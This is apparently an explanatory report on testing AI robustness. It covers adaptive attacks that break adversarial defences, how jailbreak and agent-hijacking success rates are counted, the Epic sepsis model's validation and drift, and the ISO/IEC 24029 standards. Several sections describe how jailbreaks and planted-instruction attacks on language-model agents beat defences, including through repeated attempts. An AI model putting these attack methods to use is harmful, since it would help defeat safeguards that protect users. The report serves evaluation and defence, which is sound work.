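| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9, for image classifiers | 6 failed completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13, mostly for image classifiers | All 13 did worse than their developers had claimed |
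| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12, for language models | Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most |

Some results in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) show how far off the defenses' original robustness figures were.

| Defence | Measure | Developers' figure | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing of pictures | Accuracy under attack | 32.8% | 0% |
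| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures first | Accuracy under attack | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | 50% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd, a detector | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| MetaSecAlign, for language-model agents | Attack success rate | 2% | 96% |

Most of the defences in the 2018 study hid the slopes that an attack follows, so the attack failed even though harmful changes to the input still existed. The rounding step in Goodfellow's example hid the slopes from CLEVER in much the same way. One team had dismissed a stronger attack on its random-resizing defence as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy to zero.

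Developers responded by testing more of their defences against adaptive attacks. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But all 13 defences in the 2020 study failed. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The developers of k-Winners-Take-All also stopped their attacks after 20 to 40 steps, which may have been too early. No single attack would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated.

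Testing then got worse for language models. According to Nasr and colleagues, many developers tested their defences only on fixed lists of known attacks. Two defences that add reminders of the user's real request let through as few as 1% of the attacks on such a list, but more than 95% of attacks adapted to the defence. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. NIST recommends competitions among human testers because real attackers keep tailoring their methods to particular targets and defences.

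These numbers can't be used to rank the defences, since the researchers followed each developer's own test procedure and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Developers don't always get it wrong. Two of the nine defences in the 2018 study held up, and both relied on adversarial training. One had a claimed accuracy of only 16%, far below what others were claiming, and the retest gave 15%, because its developers had already used a strong attack. The reliability of a result therefore depends mostly on how hard the tester tried to break the defence, and a developer has less reason to try hard than an outsider does.

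### The case for independent evaluators

Brown, Curtis and Goodwin of MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) for the US Department of Defense. They welcome a developer's own assessment of a model but argue that it should not replace verification by a separate evaluator. They reason that a developer wants the model to work in the field but is also "very strongly motivated" to meet the evaluation criteria.

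Independence also makes it easier to keep the test data unseen, and Brown and colleagues suggest three ways of doing this. The evaluator can prepare a new test set each time, send the developer inputs without the correct answers and score the model's outputs, or require the developer to hand over the model. They also suggest asking developers to predict their test score, because a large gap between the prediction and the result may mean that the model has overfitted its training data.

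Getting access to the model itself is by far the best of the three options for a security assessor. To run an adaptive attack, the assessor tries an input, uses the response to improve it and tries again, often thousands of times, which is impractical if every batch has to go through the developer. A fixed batch of altered inputs would repeat the mistake of testing against a list of known attacks.

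Brown and colleagues argue from experience and don't compare independent evaluations with developers' own. The three retests provide some of that evidence: in 32 of 34 defences, outsiders found weaknesses that the developers had missed. But these outsiders had access that many inspectors lack. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, could get the source code of every defence they studied. The inspector in Chen's scheme has only part of the system and runs attacks that are not adapted to it, which is similar to the testing that failed before. An independent assessor should therefore ask for the same access as the developer. If the developer refuses, the report should describe the measured attack success rate as a minimum.

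### One attempt or a hundred?

A success rate also depends on how often the attacker may try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 2%, this gives an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. But a 2% success rate on the first attempt can also arise in other ways.

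| Illustration (invented systems): share of cases with at least one success | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half the cases fail 4% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 2% of cases always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A test with one attempt per case can't distinguish these systems, even though they need different remedies. Limiting the number of attempts would protect the first system but wouldn't help the third, whose developer needs to find and fix the few cases that always fail.

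Repeating attacks can raise their success rate, but by less than a calculation from the single-attempt rate would predict. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), covers attacks that take over agents through planted instructions. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when testers repeated the attacks. If every attack had had the same 57% chance on each attempt, the rate would have reached 82% after two attempts and 92% after three. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks worked almost every time while others rarely or never did. Testers should measure the rate at several numbers of attempts, because the single-attempt rate alone would have underestimated the danger from a persistent attacker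 here, and the calculation would have overestimated it.

The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. People do learn, so their chances may improve with each attempt. But a service that locks an account after five suspicious requests can stop them early.

Some reports count attempts instead of cases. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 21,000, so even the model with the lowest rate was hijacked about 100 times. These rates also depend on the contestants' skill, because a crowd of beginners would add many failed attempts without making any model safer.

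Image classifiers that use randomness have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defended classifier misread an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time when they submitted it repeatedly. At 5%, someone who kept submitting the same picture would probably get a wrong answer within 14 tries. When Athalye and colleagues tested a defense based on random resizing, they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The attack still succeeded on every picture, which luck can't explain under that rule.

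### When can two success rates be compared?

Counting rules cause problems when someone compares two attacks or two systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a fair comparison of attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must do so accurately. The paper focuses on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a language model comply with a request it should refuse.

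Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first condition is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and picked the most harmful one, but had generated only one response with the older method. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed 98% of the time if given 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

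Chouldechova and colleagues measured how often repeated requests succeed without any jailbreak method. Another study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with up to about 50 attempts per request. The best method had a success rate of 88%, compared with 31% for sending each request once, unaltered. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with the model set to answer more randomly, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different program to judge the responses, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. Even so, most of the best method's apparent advantage may have come from repeated attempts.

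The second condition fails if the test cases don't represent what the assessor wants to prevent. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one in ten requests in the political activities category. A model that answered only the other requests would get a high attack success rate, even though its answers wouldn't clearly break the policy.

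It also fails if the judge makes mistakes. Most testers use a program, often another language model, to decide whether each attack succeeded. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a).

In an example from the paper, attacks succeed equally often on two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The error rates below follow from the paper's figures.

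| | True success rate | Successes recognised (t) | Failures miscounted (f) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two common kinds of judge often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

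If people check a sample of responses from each system, the assessor can estimate t and f and recover the true rate as (reported rate − f)/(t − f). For system B, this is (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%. The correction matters most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 1% and the judge recognises 90% of successes but counts 5% of failures as successes, the reported rate will be 5.9%, and about 85% of the counted successes will be false. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking all their attacks by hand.

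None of this is necessary if the assessor only wants to show that a system has a weakness, because a single genuine success proves that under any counting rule.

### How much effort does an attack take?

When attacks succeed against almost every defence, success rates no longer help an assessor tell a weak defence from a stronger one. Measuring the effort behind the attacks might help. An assessor can record the number of inputs the attacker submits, the computing time, or the hours experts spend before their first success.

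The effort an attack takes varies widely. An attacker could fool the classifier that misread unaltered pictures just by resubmitting those pictures. Tramèr and colleagues defeated k-Winners-Take-All by evaluating 20,000 randomly altered copies of a picture at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per picture. According to Nasr and colleagues, a well-known automated attack on language models uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short piece of text.

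Expert hours are the natural unit for attacks that depend on human ingenuity. Suppose five teams each have 40 hours to break a defence.

| Illustration (invented defences) | Hours to first success | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Defence R | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 3 hours |
| Defence S | 12, 20, 31, and two teams without success | 31 hours |

Both defences fail, but S takes about ten times as long to break. The median is more suitable than the mean because nobody knows how long the last two teams would have needed. The result depends on the teams' skill, so a comparison needs the same teams or similar ones. It also covers only the first success. If the winning team can publish its method and anyone can copy it in a minute, the 31 hours needed for the first attack offer little protection against the second. An assessor should therefore also record whether the attack works on other cases and how long it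 takes to repeat.

Some researchers doubt that an attacker's effort should count. Athalye and colleagues write that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the first defence is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed themselves large computing resources and did not study how hard each defence was to break. They accept that some security rests on how much computation an attack needs, as in cryptography, where breaking a code would take more than anyone has. But they don't think a defence deserves credit if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day.

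They are right about small differences, and about any attacker who can copy the model and work on it in private. But a hospital can limit an attacker who has to go through its own system. If it blocks anyone who submits 1,000 unusual images, it will stop an attack that needs two million images but not one that needs 14. Effort is therefore a useful measure when the assessor can compare it with a limit the system enforces.

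### Are these attackers realistic?

Few real attackers know a model's internal values, own a computing cluster and have years of practice at breaking defences. One researcher, Nicholas Carlini, took part in all three large retests. A hospital could reasonably object that worst-case scores measure robustness against an attacker it will never meet, and that using them might lead it to reject a useful defence.

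A defence that fails against a strong attacker may still help against a weaker or less informed one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) studies nine defences and treats it as an open question whether those that fail against white-box attackers might still work against adaptive attackers who can't see inside the model. Athalye and colleagues mention that one of the defences they broke may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it processes images. Nasr and colleagues defeated all the filters they tested, but say that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

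But weaker attackers have done well too. The attack on MELON that succeeded 76% of the time used no knowledge of the defence, and participants in the competition by Nasr and colleagues succeeded with only limited information. A defence that depends on secrets may also fail all at once if they leak. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues think any convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can submit inputs to it.

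Brown and colleagues, by contrast, recommend worst-case tests even where deliberate manipulation is unlikely, because such tests may reveal weaknesses in the model. They advise evaluators to report both average and worst-case performance at a range of perturbation sizes. Their advice is sensible, but a weakness that only a precisely calculated change can expose may never matter in a clinic where nobody is attacking the model.

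Worst-case scores can also be too optimistic. They usually assume that the attacker makes only small changes to the picture, but a real attacker may be able to rotate it, cover part of it or substitute another patient's. The assumed attacker may therefore know more than a real one but have fewer options. An assessor can deal with both problems by testing the model against several kinds of attacker. If an outsider with 20 attempts succeeds in 3% of cases and an insider with full access in 90%, the hospital learns that its defence depends on keeping the model's details secret, and it can decide how far it trusts the people who know them.

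## What do users need to know once a model is deployed?

End users usually can't run robustness tests. A nurse who gets a clear result from a retinal model has only one photograph and nothing to check the result against. Someone else has to tell the nurse where the model works, how much worse it gets elsewhere, and how to notice when photographs fall outside the tested conditions.

### From a test result to instructions

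Suppose a retinal model has a recall of 92% on photographs from one make of camera in normal light, and 82% in dim light. A nurse can use these figures only if someone has specified what to do in each lighting condition.

| Illustration (invented model): conditions | Expected performance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, camera X, normal light | Misses 8 of 100 diseased eyes | Act on the result |
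| Adults, camera X, dim light | Misses 18 of 100 diseased eyes | Retake the photograph in better light, or send it to a specialist |
| Children, or any other camera | Unknown, because nobody has tested it | Do not use the result |

Without the last row, a nurse could easily assume that the first row covers every camera. The nurse must also be able to tell which conditions apply. "Dim light" is vague, so it would be better if the software measured each photograph's brightness and displayed the matching row.

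A nurse who gets a clear result needs to know how often clear results are wrong, and recall still doesn't measure that. Like precision, this error rate depends on how common the disease is. The next illustration uses the two disease rates from the Thai regions and assumes that the model correctly clears 95% of healthy patients in either light.

| Illustration: wrong results per 1,000 clear results | Normal light | Dim light |
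|---|---|---|
| Region with 6% disease | 5 | 12 |
| Region with 32% disease | 38 | 82 |

A clear result from a dim room in the first region is more trustworthy than one from a well-lit room in the second. A supplier can't give every clinic the same figure for how trustworthy a clear result is, because that figure depends on the local disease rate.

### What hospitals were told about the Epic sepsis model

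Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software keeps the records of more than half of US hospitals, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

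Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold of 6, the paper's figures imply the following counts.

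| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It alerted on 18% of hospitalisations, so random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18% of the cases.

Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently, so the difference between their AUCs can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. He thought this definition had little clinical meaning, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

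The timing of a model's predictions matters a great deal. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same sepsis model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, varying only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
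| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A doctor who has already ordered antibiotics learns little from an alert, so the last row is the most relevant to users. In that row, the model did slightly worse than guessing. The decline may be partly because the records contained fewer clinical orders at that early point, which left the model with less data.

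Epic disputed the 2021 study, arguing that the researchers had picked a low alert limit, which would suit a rapid-response team, and that hospitals need to tune the model before use (statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But the limit they used, 6, was within Epic's own suggested range of 5 to 8. A higher limit would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. It could not have improved the AUC, which covers every possible limit.

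Epic's stronger point was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom staff might otherwise have missed. About one in 38 hospitalisations with an alert involved such a patient. Whether finding these patients is worth the extra work depends on what staff do with the alerts. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) describes an independent study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, which found that the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

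### The second version, and why the alert limit doesn't travel

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared. It released the model in August 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, while more than 100 still used the original.

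In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the new model on its own past patients. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
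|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert limit that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model ranked patients better than the old one at every site, and Epic's own AUC figure of 0.83 to 0.86 was a fair summary this time. But a hospital could not have worked out where to set its limit from a single AUC. If Michigan had copied Emory's limit of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases.

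The last row of the table also matters to users. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. The Thai test left out unreadable photographs in much the same way. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

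It isn't clear how a hospital should deal with the many false alarms. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for instance for eight hours after the first. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tried this on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, using the new model without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. With silencing, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms suppressed later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. The loss in practice may be smaller, because a nurse can keep watching a patient after the first alert.

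The model's errors also varied with age. Among patients without sepsis, it flagged under 1% of those younger than 34 but 32% of those older than 69 at the same threshold.

A notice for the Michigan wards could therefore read: "With the alert limit set at 14, the system catches about six in ten of the sepsis cases it can score. About one in eight flagged patients has sepsis, so examine the patient before treating. The system gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Never wait just because there is no alert." Another hospital would need different numbers, and perhaps a separate line for older patients.

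### Checking performance in use

Hospitals had to find out most of this themselves. At the time of the 2021 study, the sepsis model had not needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and no formal system tracked its performance across sites, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in actual use and detect declines. The request doesn't oblige anyone to monitor a device, so monitoring still falls largely to hospitals and suppliers.

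The most direct check is for staff to choose recent cases at random, establish the correct answers and calculate the model's accuracy. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft requires staff to do this regularly, and more often where the risk is higher, and to compare the results with the thresholds from the original validation.

The sample has to be large enough to support a decision. Suppose the threshold is 85% and a model gets 82% of 200 labelled cases right. The typical sampling error is √(0.82 × 0.18/200), or 2.7 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 77% to 87%, which includes the threshold.

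| Illustration: 82% correct, threshold 85% | 95% interval | Does it show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cases | About 77% to 87% | No |
| 2,000 cases | About 80% to 84% | Yes |

About 630 cases would have been enough, but collecting them at 20 labelled cases a week would take over seven months. The small sample doesn't show that the model meets the threshold either. If mistakes are dangerous, the hospital could have people review more of the results while it collects further cases.

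If staff draw the sample only from alerts, they will never find the cases the model missed. The model can also affect the labels. The consensus definition of sepsis used in the 2026 study counts an infection as suspected when staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, which can make a false alarm look like a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model came into use, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the effect in individual patients.

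### Warning signs that need no labels

Drift detection compares recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones, so it can raise an alarm before anyone knows the correct answers. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) looked back at the alerts that the sepsis model's first version issued when COVID-19 arrived.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
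|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The share had stayed at 9% or 10% for the previous eight weeks, so an alarm set at 12% would have gone off in the second week after the first case. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses complained about how many alerts there were.

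The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so the rise doesn't prove that it had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and those patients tend to be healthier. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the wards emptied, the share would still have risen to 14%. The remaining increase could be because patients were sicker or because the model mistook COVID-19 for sepsis. But whatever the cause, staff had 43% more alerts to deal with. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that Singh thinks hospitals need a way to handle such surges even if the alerts are accurate.

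Drift detection works on groups of cases. A detector can instead check each input and pass unfamiliar ones to a specialist, like the hospital's monitor described earlier. Suppose a clinic photographs 200 patients a day and sets its detector to flag 5% of ordinary photographs. A specialist then reads about ten a day. If the clinic buys a new camera and the detector flags 60%, the specialist gets 120, which may be more than they can read. The clinic should decide beforehand how many flagged photographs a day would make it stop using the model.

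Such a detector can miss a harmful change, because a familiar input may now have a different correct answer. It can also flag inputs that the model handles well.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A warning sign doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen. Some methods try to estimate the fall from unlabelled data.

Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy on new data from the probability that the model gives to its chosen answers. The tester first uses labelled baseline data to set a confidence threshold, so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time and 90% of its predictions have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 78% of predictions at a new clinic exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy there is 78%. The estimate will be too high if the new conditions make the model assign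 high confidence to wrong answers, as with the retinal model in the earlier illustration, which gave 99% to the wrong answer after a slight blur.

The tester can also compare separately trained models. When two models disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 12% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so their average error rate is at least 6%. That minimum holds under any shift, but the true rate could be far higher, because the models may make the same mistakes.

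The tester needs more models and a further assumption to get an estimate rather than a minimum. In many of Miller and colleagues' tests, models' accuracy on shifted data followed a straight line when plotted against their baseline accuracy. When this happens, the agreement between pairs of models often follows nearly the same line. The tester can fit the line to the agreement figures, which need no labels, and use it to predict a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its baseline accuracy. If the agreement figures don't form a line, the tester should not trust the prediction.

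No method of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose the COVID model described earlier predicts the disease for 100 patients in 2020, and 90 of them have it. Two years later, it makes the same prediction for 100 patients with identical records, but only 40 have it. The inputs, answers and confidence are the same in both years, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate both times, and at least one estimate will be wrong. Every such method therefore assumes something about how the data changed, and only labelled cases can test that assumption. A small sample may be enough. Here, 30 labelled patients would almost certainly reveal the fall from 90% to 40%.

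### Can a score show whether one prediction is reliable?

An accuracy figure for a whole clinic is of limited use to a doctor deciding about one patient. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) propose scoring each prediction by how wrong the model could be before that prediction changed. Most scores for single predictions instead estimate how uncertain the prediction is, which is hard when the training data were few or unlike the new cases.

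Their method applies to generative classifiers, which assign a probability to every combination of a class and a set of features. Imagine replacing a fraction ε of the model's probability distribution with any other distribution. The score is the smallest ε for which some replacement would stop the predicted class from being the clear favourite. Let p₁ be the probability of the predicted class together with the patient's features, and p₂ the same for the runner-up. Then

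ε = (p₁ − p₂)/(1 + p₁ − p₂).

| Illustration (invented patients, two classes) | How common the features are | Confidence in the prediction | p₁ | p₂ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 10% of patients | 80% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.057 |
| Patient 2 | 0.2% of patients | 95% | 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The model is more confident about patient 2, yet a much smaller error in the model could overturn that prediction, because patients like this one are rare. A low score can therefore mean either that the model was nearly undecided or that the patient is unusual. This may partly explain why the method copes with distribution shift, though Detavernier and De Bock say they still want to understand why it works and in which contexts.

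They tested this score and a variant on generated data with three classes and four features. The classifier was naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent within each class. They trained it on 25, 50 or 100 examples, with no shift or one of two degrees of shift, and repeated each combination with 100 training sets. They then ranked the predictions on 1,000 test cases from most to least robust and measured the accuracy of the top-ranked share. The two robustness scores outperformed five measures of uncertainty more clearly as the training set got smaller and the shift got larger. With more data and no shift, the robustness scores were competitive with those measures. Results for the robustness scores dropped considerably only when the smallest training set was combined with the largest shift.

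A hospital could use such a ranking to accept the most robust 70% of predictions and have a doctor review the rest. The hospital would need labelled cases to measure the accuracy of that 70%, because a score of 0.057 has no obvious meaning by itself. A prediction can also be very robust but wrong if the model has thoroughly learned a false pattern. The results come from one simple classifier and artificial data, so they don't yet justify relying on the score in a clinic. Detavernier and De Bock plan to test deep networks and real data.

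### Changes that make earlier results stale

When performance declines, the usual remedy is to update or retrain the model (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*). But the earlier test results were measured on the old model, so they may not apply to the new one.

The model can change before its first day of use. Engineers often store a network's internal values with fewer digits so that it can run on cheaper or faster hardware. If a patient's score is 0.503 and the alert limit is 0.5, a rounding error that lowers the score to 0.498 removes the alert. Doing the same calculations in a different order can have a similar effect, because computers round after each step. ISO/IEC's draft therefore recommends testing the converted network against the original thresholds.

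Accuracy alone may not reveal the difference between two versions of a model, because new errors and corrections can cancel out. Running both versions on the same cases and counting the changed answers would show it.

An update can also change what a score means. The University of Michigan used an alert limit of 6 with the first sepsis model, but the second model needed a limit of 14 there to catch 60% of cases. In the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, the second model gave a score of about 13 or more in a quarter of hospitalisations. A hospital that kept its old limit of 6 would have flagged over a quarter of its patients, compared with about 14% at the limit of 25 that Epic recommended for initial evaluation. Instructions for staff should therefore name the version and its alert limit, particularly while both versions are in use under nearly the same name.

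Some models keep learning from new cases after deployment, so they have no fixed version to name. For these, the draft requires testing on both new and earlier data and recording each result. A model that adapts to winter patients may get worse at recognising illness in summer patients, and tests on recent cases alone would not reveal this until the following summer.

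## What do standards and law require to be shown?

A supplier has to give a hospital only the robustness figures that a contract or law requires. Contracts and laws often leave the technical details to standards, which are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding.

The main standards on robustness are the three parts of ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of test methods. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft dated December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June, so its requirements may change before publication.

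### Six steps and three kinds of evidence

Part 1 describes a typical workflow for deciding whether a neural network is robust.

| Step | Illustration (invented retinal model) |
|---|---|
| 1. State the robustness goals | In dim light, recall may drop by at most 5 points |
| 2. Plan the tests | Photograph 2,000 patients with the disease in normal and dim light |
| 3. Conduct the tests | Run the model on both sets of photographs |
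| 4. Analyse the outcome | Recall drops from 92% to 85% |
| 5. Interpret the results | The 7-point drop is too large to be due to chance |
| 6. Decide whether the model meets the goals | It does not |

If the model fails, the team goes back to whichever earlier step needs correcting, where it can plan a better test or modify the metrics. Changing a metric is useful if the original was a poor choice, but the risk is that the team will look for one that the model will pass. Part 1 mentions that stakeholders can approve the criteria in step 1. A hospital that had approved them would at least notice if they changed.

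The tests can use three kinds of method, each of which answers a different question.

| Method | Question about the system | Question when conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Does performance reach the target? | How much does measured performance change? |
| Formal | Can we prove a property across the domain of use? | Do the new conditions still fall within the range of the proof? |
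| Empirical | Is the behaviour we observe satisfactory? | Is it still satisfactory in other scenarios? |

Empirical methods include field trials, expert judgement and observation, as when Beede's team watched nurses use the Thai screening software. Another observer might have judged the same clinics differently, but rerunning a statistical test on the same data should give the same score. ISO/IEC therefore considers both kinds of method usually necessary and treats each method as a partial indicator of robustness.

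### What formal methods can settle

According to ISO/IEC, a formal method can prove that a network has a property, find a counterexample or end without a conclusion. Abstract interpretation, one of the faster but conservative methods, follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a pixel value x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and a tiny network calculates 3x and 2x separately, then subtracts 2x from 3x. The simplest version of the method calculates that 3x is between 1.2 and 1.8 and that 2x is between 0.8 and 1.2. It then gives a range of 0 to 1 for the difference, because it doesn't keep track of both numbers coming from the same x. The difference is actually x itself, which is never below 0.4. This version therefore can't prove that the result stays above 0.1, even though it does.

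Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard covers four properties, according to its table of contents: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. The Part 3 draft explains how they apply to statistical tests. Stability means that the output stays the same when the input varies, and sensitivity concerns how much the output changes. Relevance concerns which parts of an input influenced the output, and whether a person finds that influence acceptable. Reachability applies when a network controls something over time, such as a drone, and concerns whether the drone can ever enter a forbidden zone.

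Reachability is the hardest of the four to test by sampling. Each decision affects the next input, so the tester has to examine whole sequences of decisions and can easily miss a rare one that ends badly. The draft recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the network's output is simple enough for a large sample of sequences to cover the possibilities.

### What the Part 3 draft requires at each stage

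The draft covers a system's whole life cycle. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a supplier who wants to do only what is required can leave out anything marked "should".

| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Document the robustness objectives and metrics; set and justify thresholds, or leave them to the next stage | Describe the expected perturbations, with their variability and intensity |
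| Design and development | Describe the data; define the assessment scheme and thresholds; add thresholds for newly discovered risks | – |
| Verification and validation | Cover the domain of use as fully as possible; test each part of it against its own threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the content of the test data independent of the training data |
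| Deployment | In any check of a converted model, take account of changed number formats and reordered calculations | Check that conversion to new hardware or software has not broken a threshold |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect representative data and test against the original thresholds, at a frequency that suits the risk | – |
| Continuous validation, for models that keep learning | Test on both new and earlier data, and record the results | – |
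| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original validation and the later checks; document how the model and its domain have changed | Use several data sets that represent current use |
| Retirement | – | Make a final assessment, to help the designers of the replacement |

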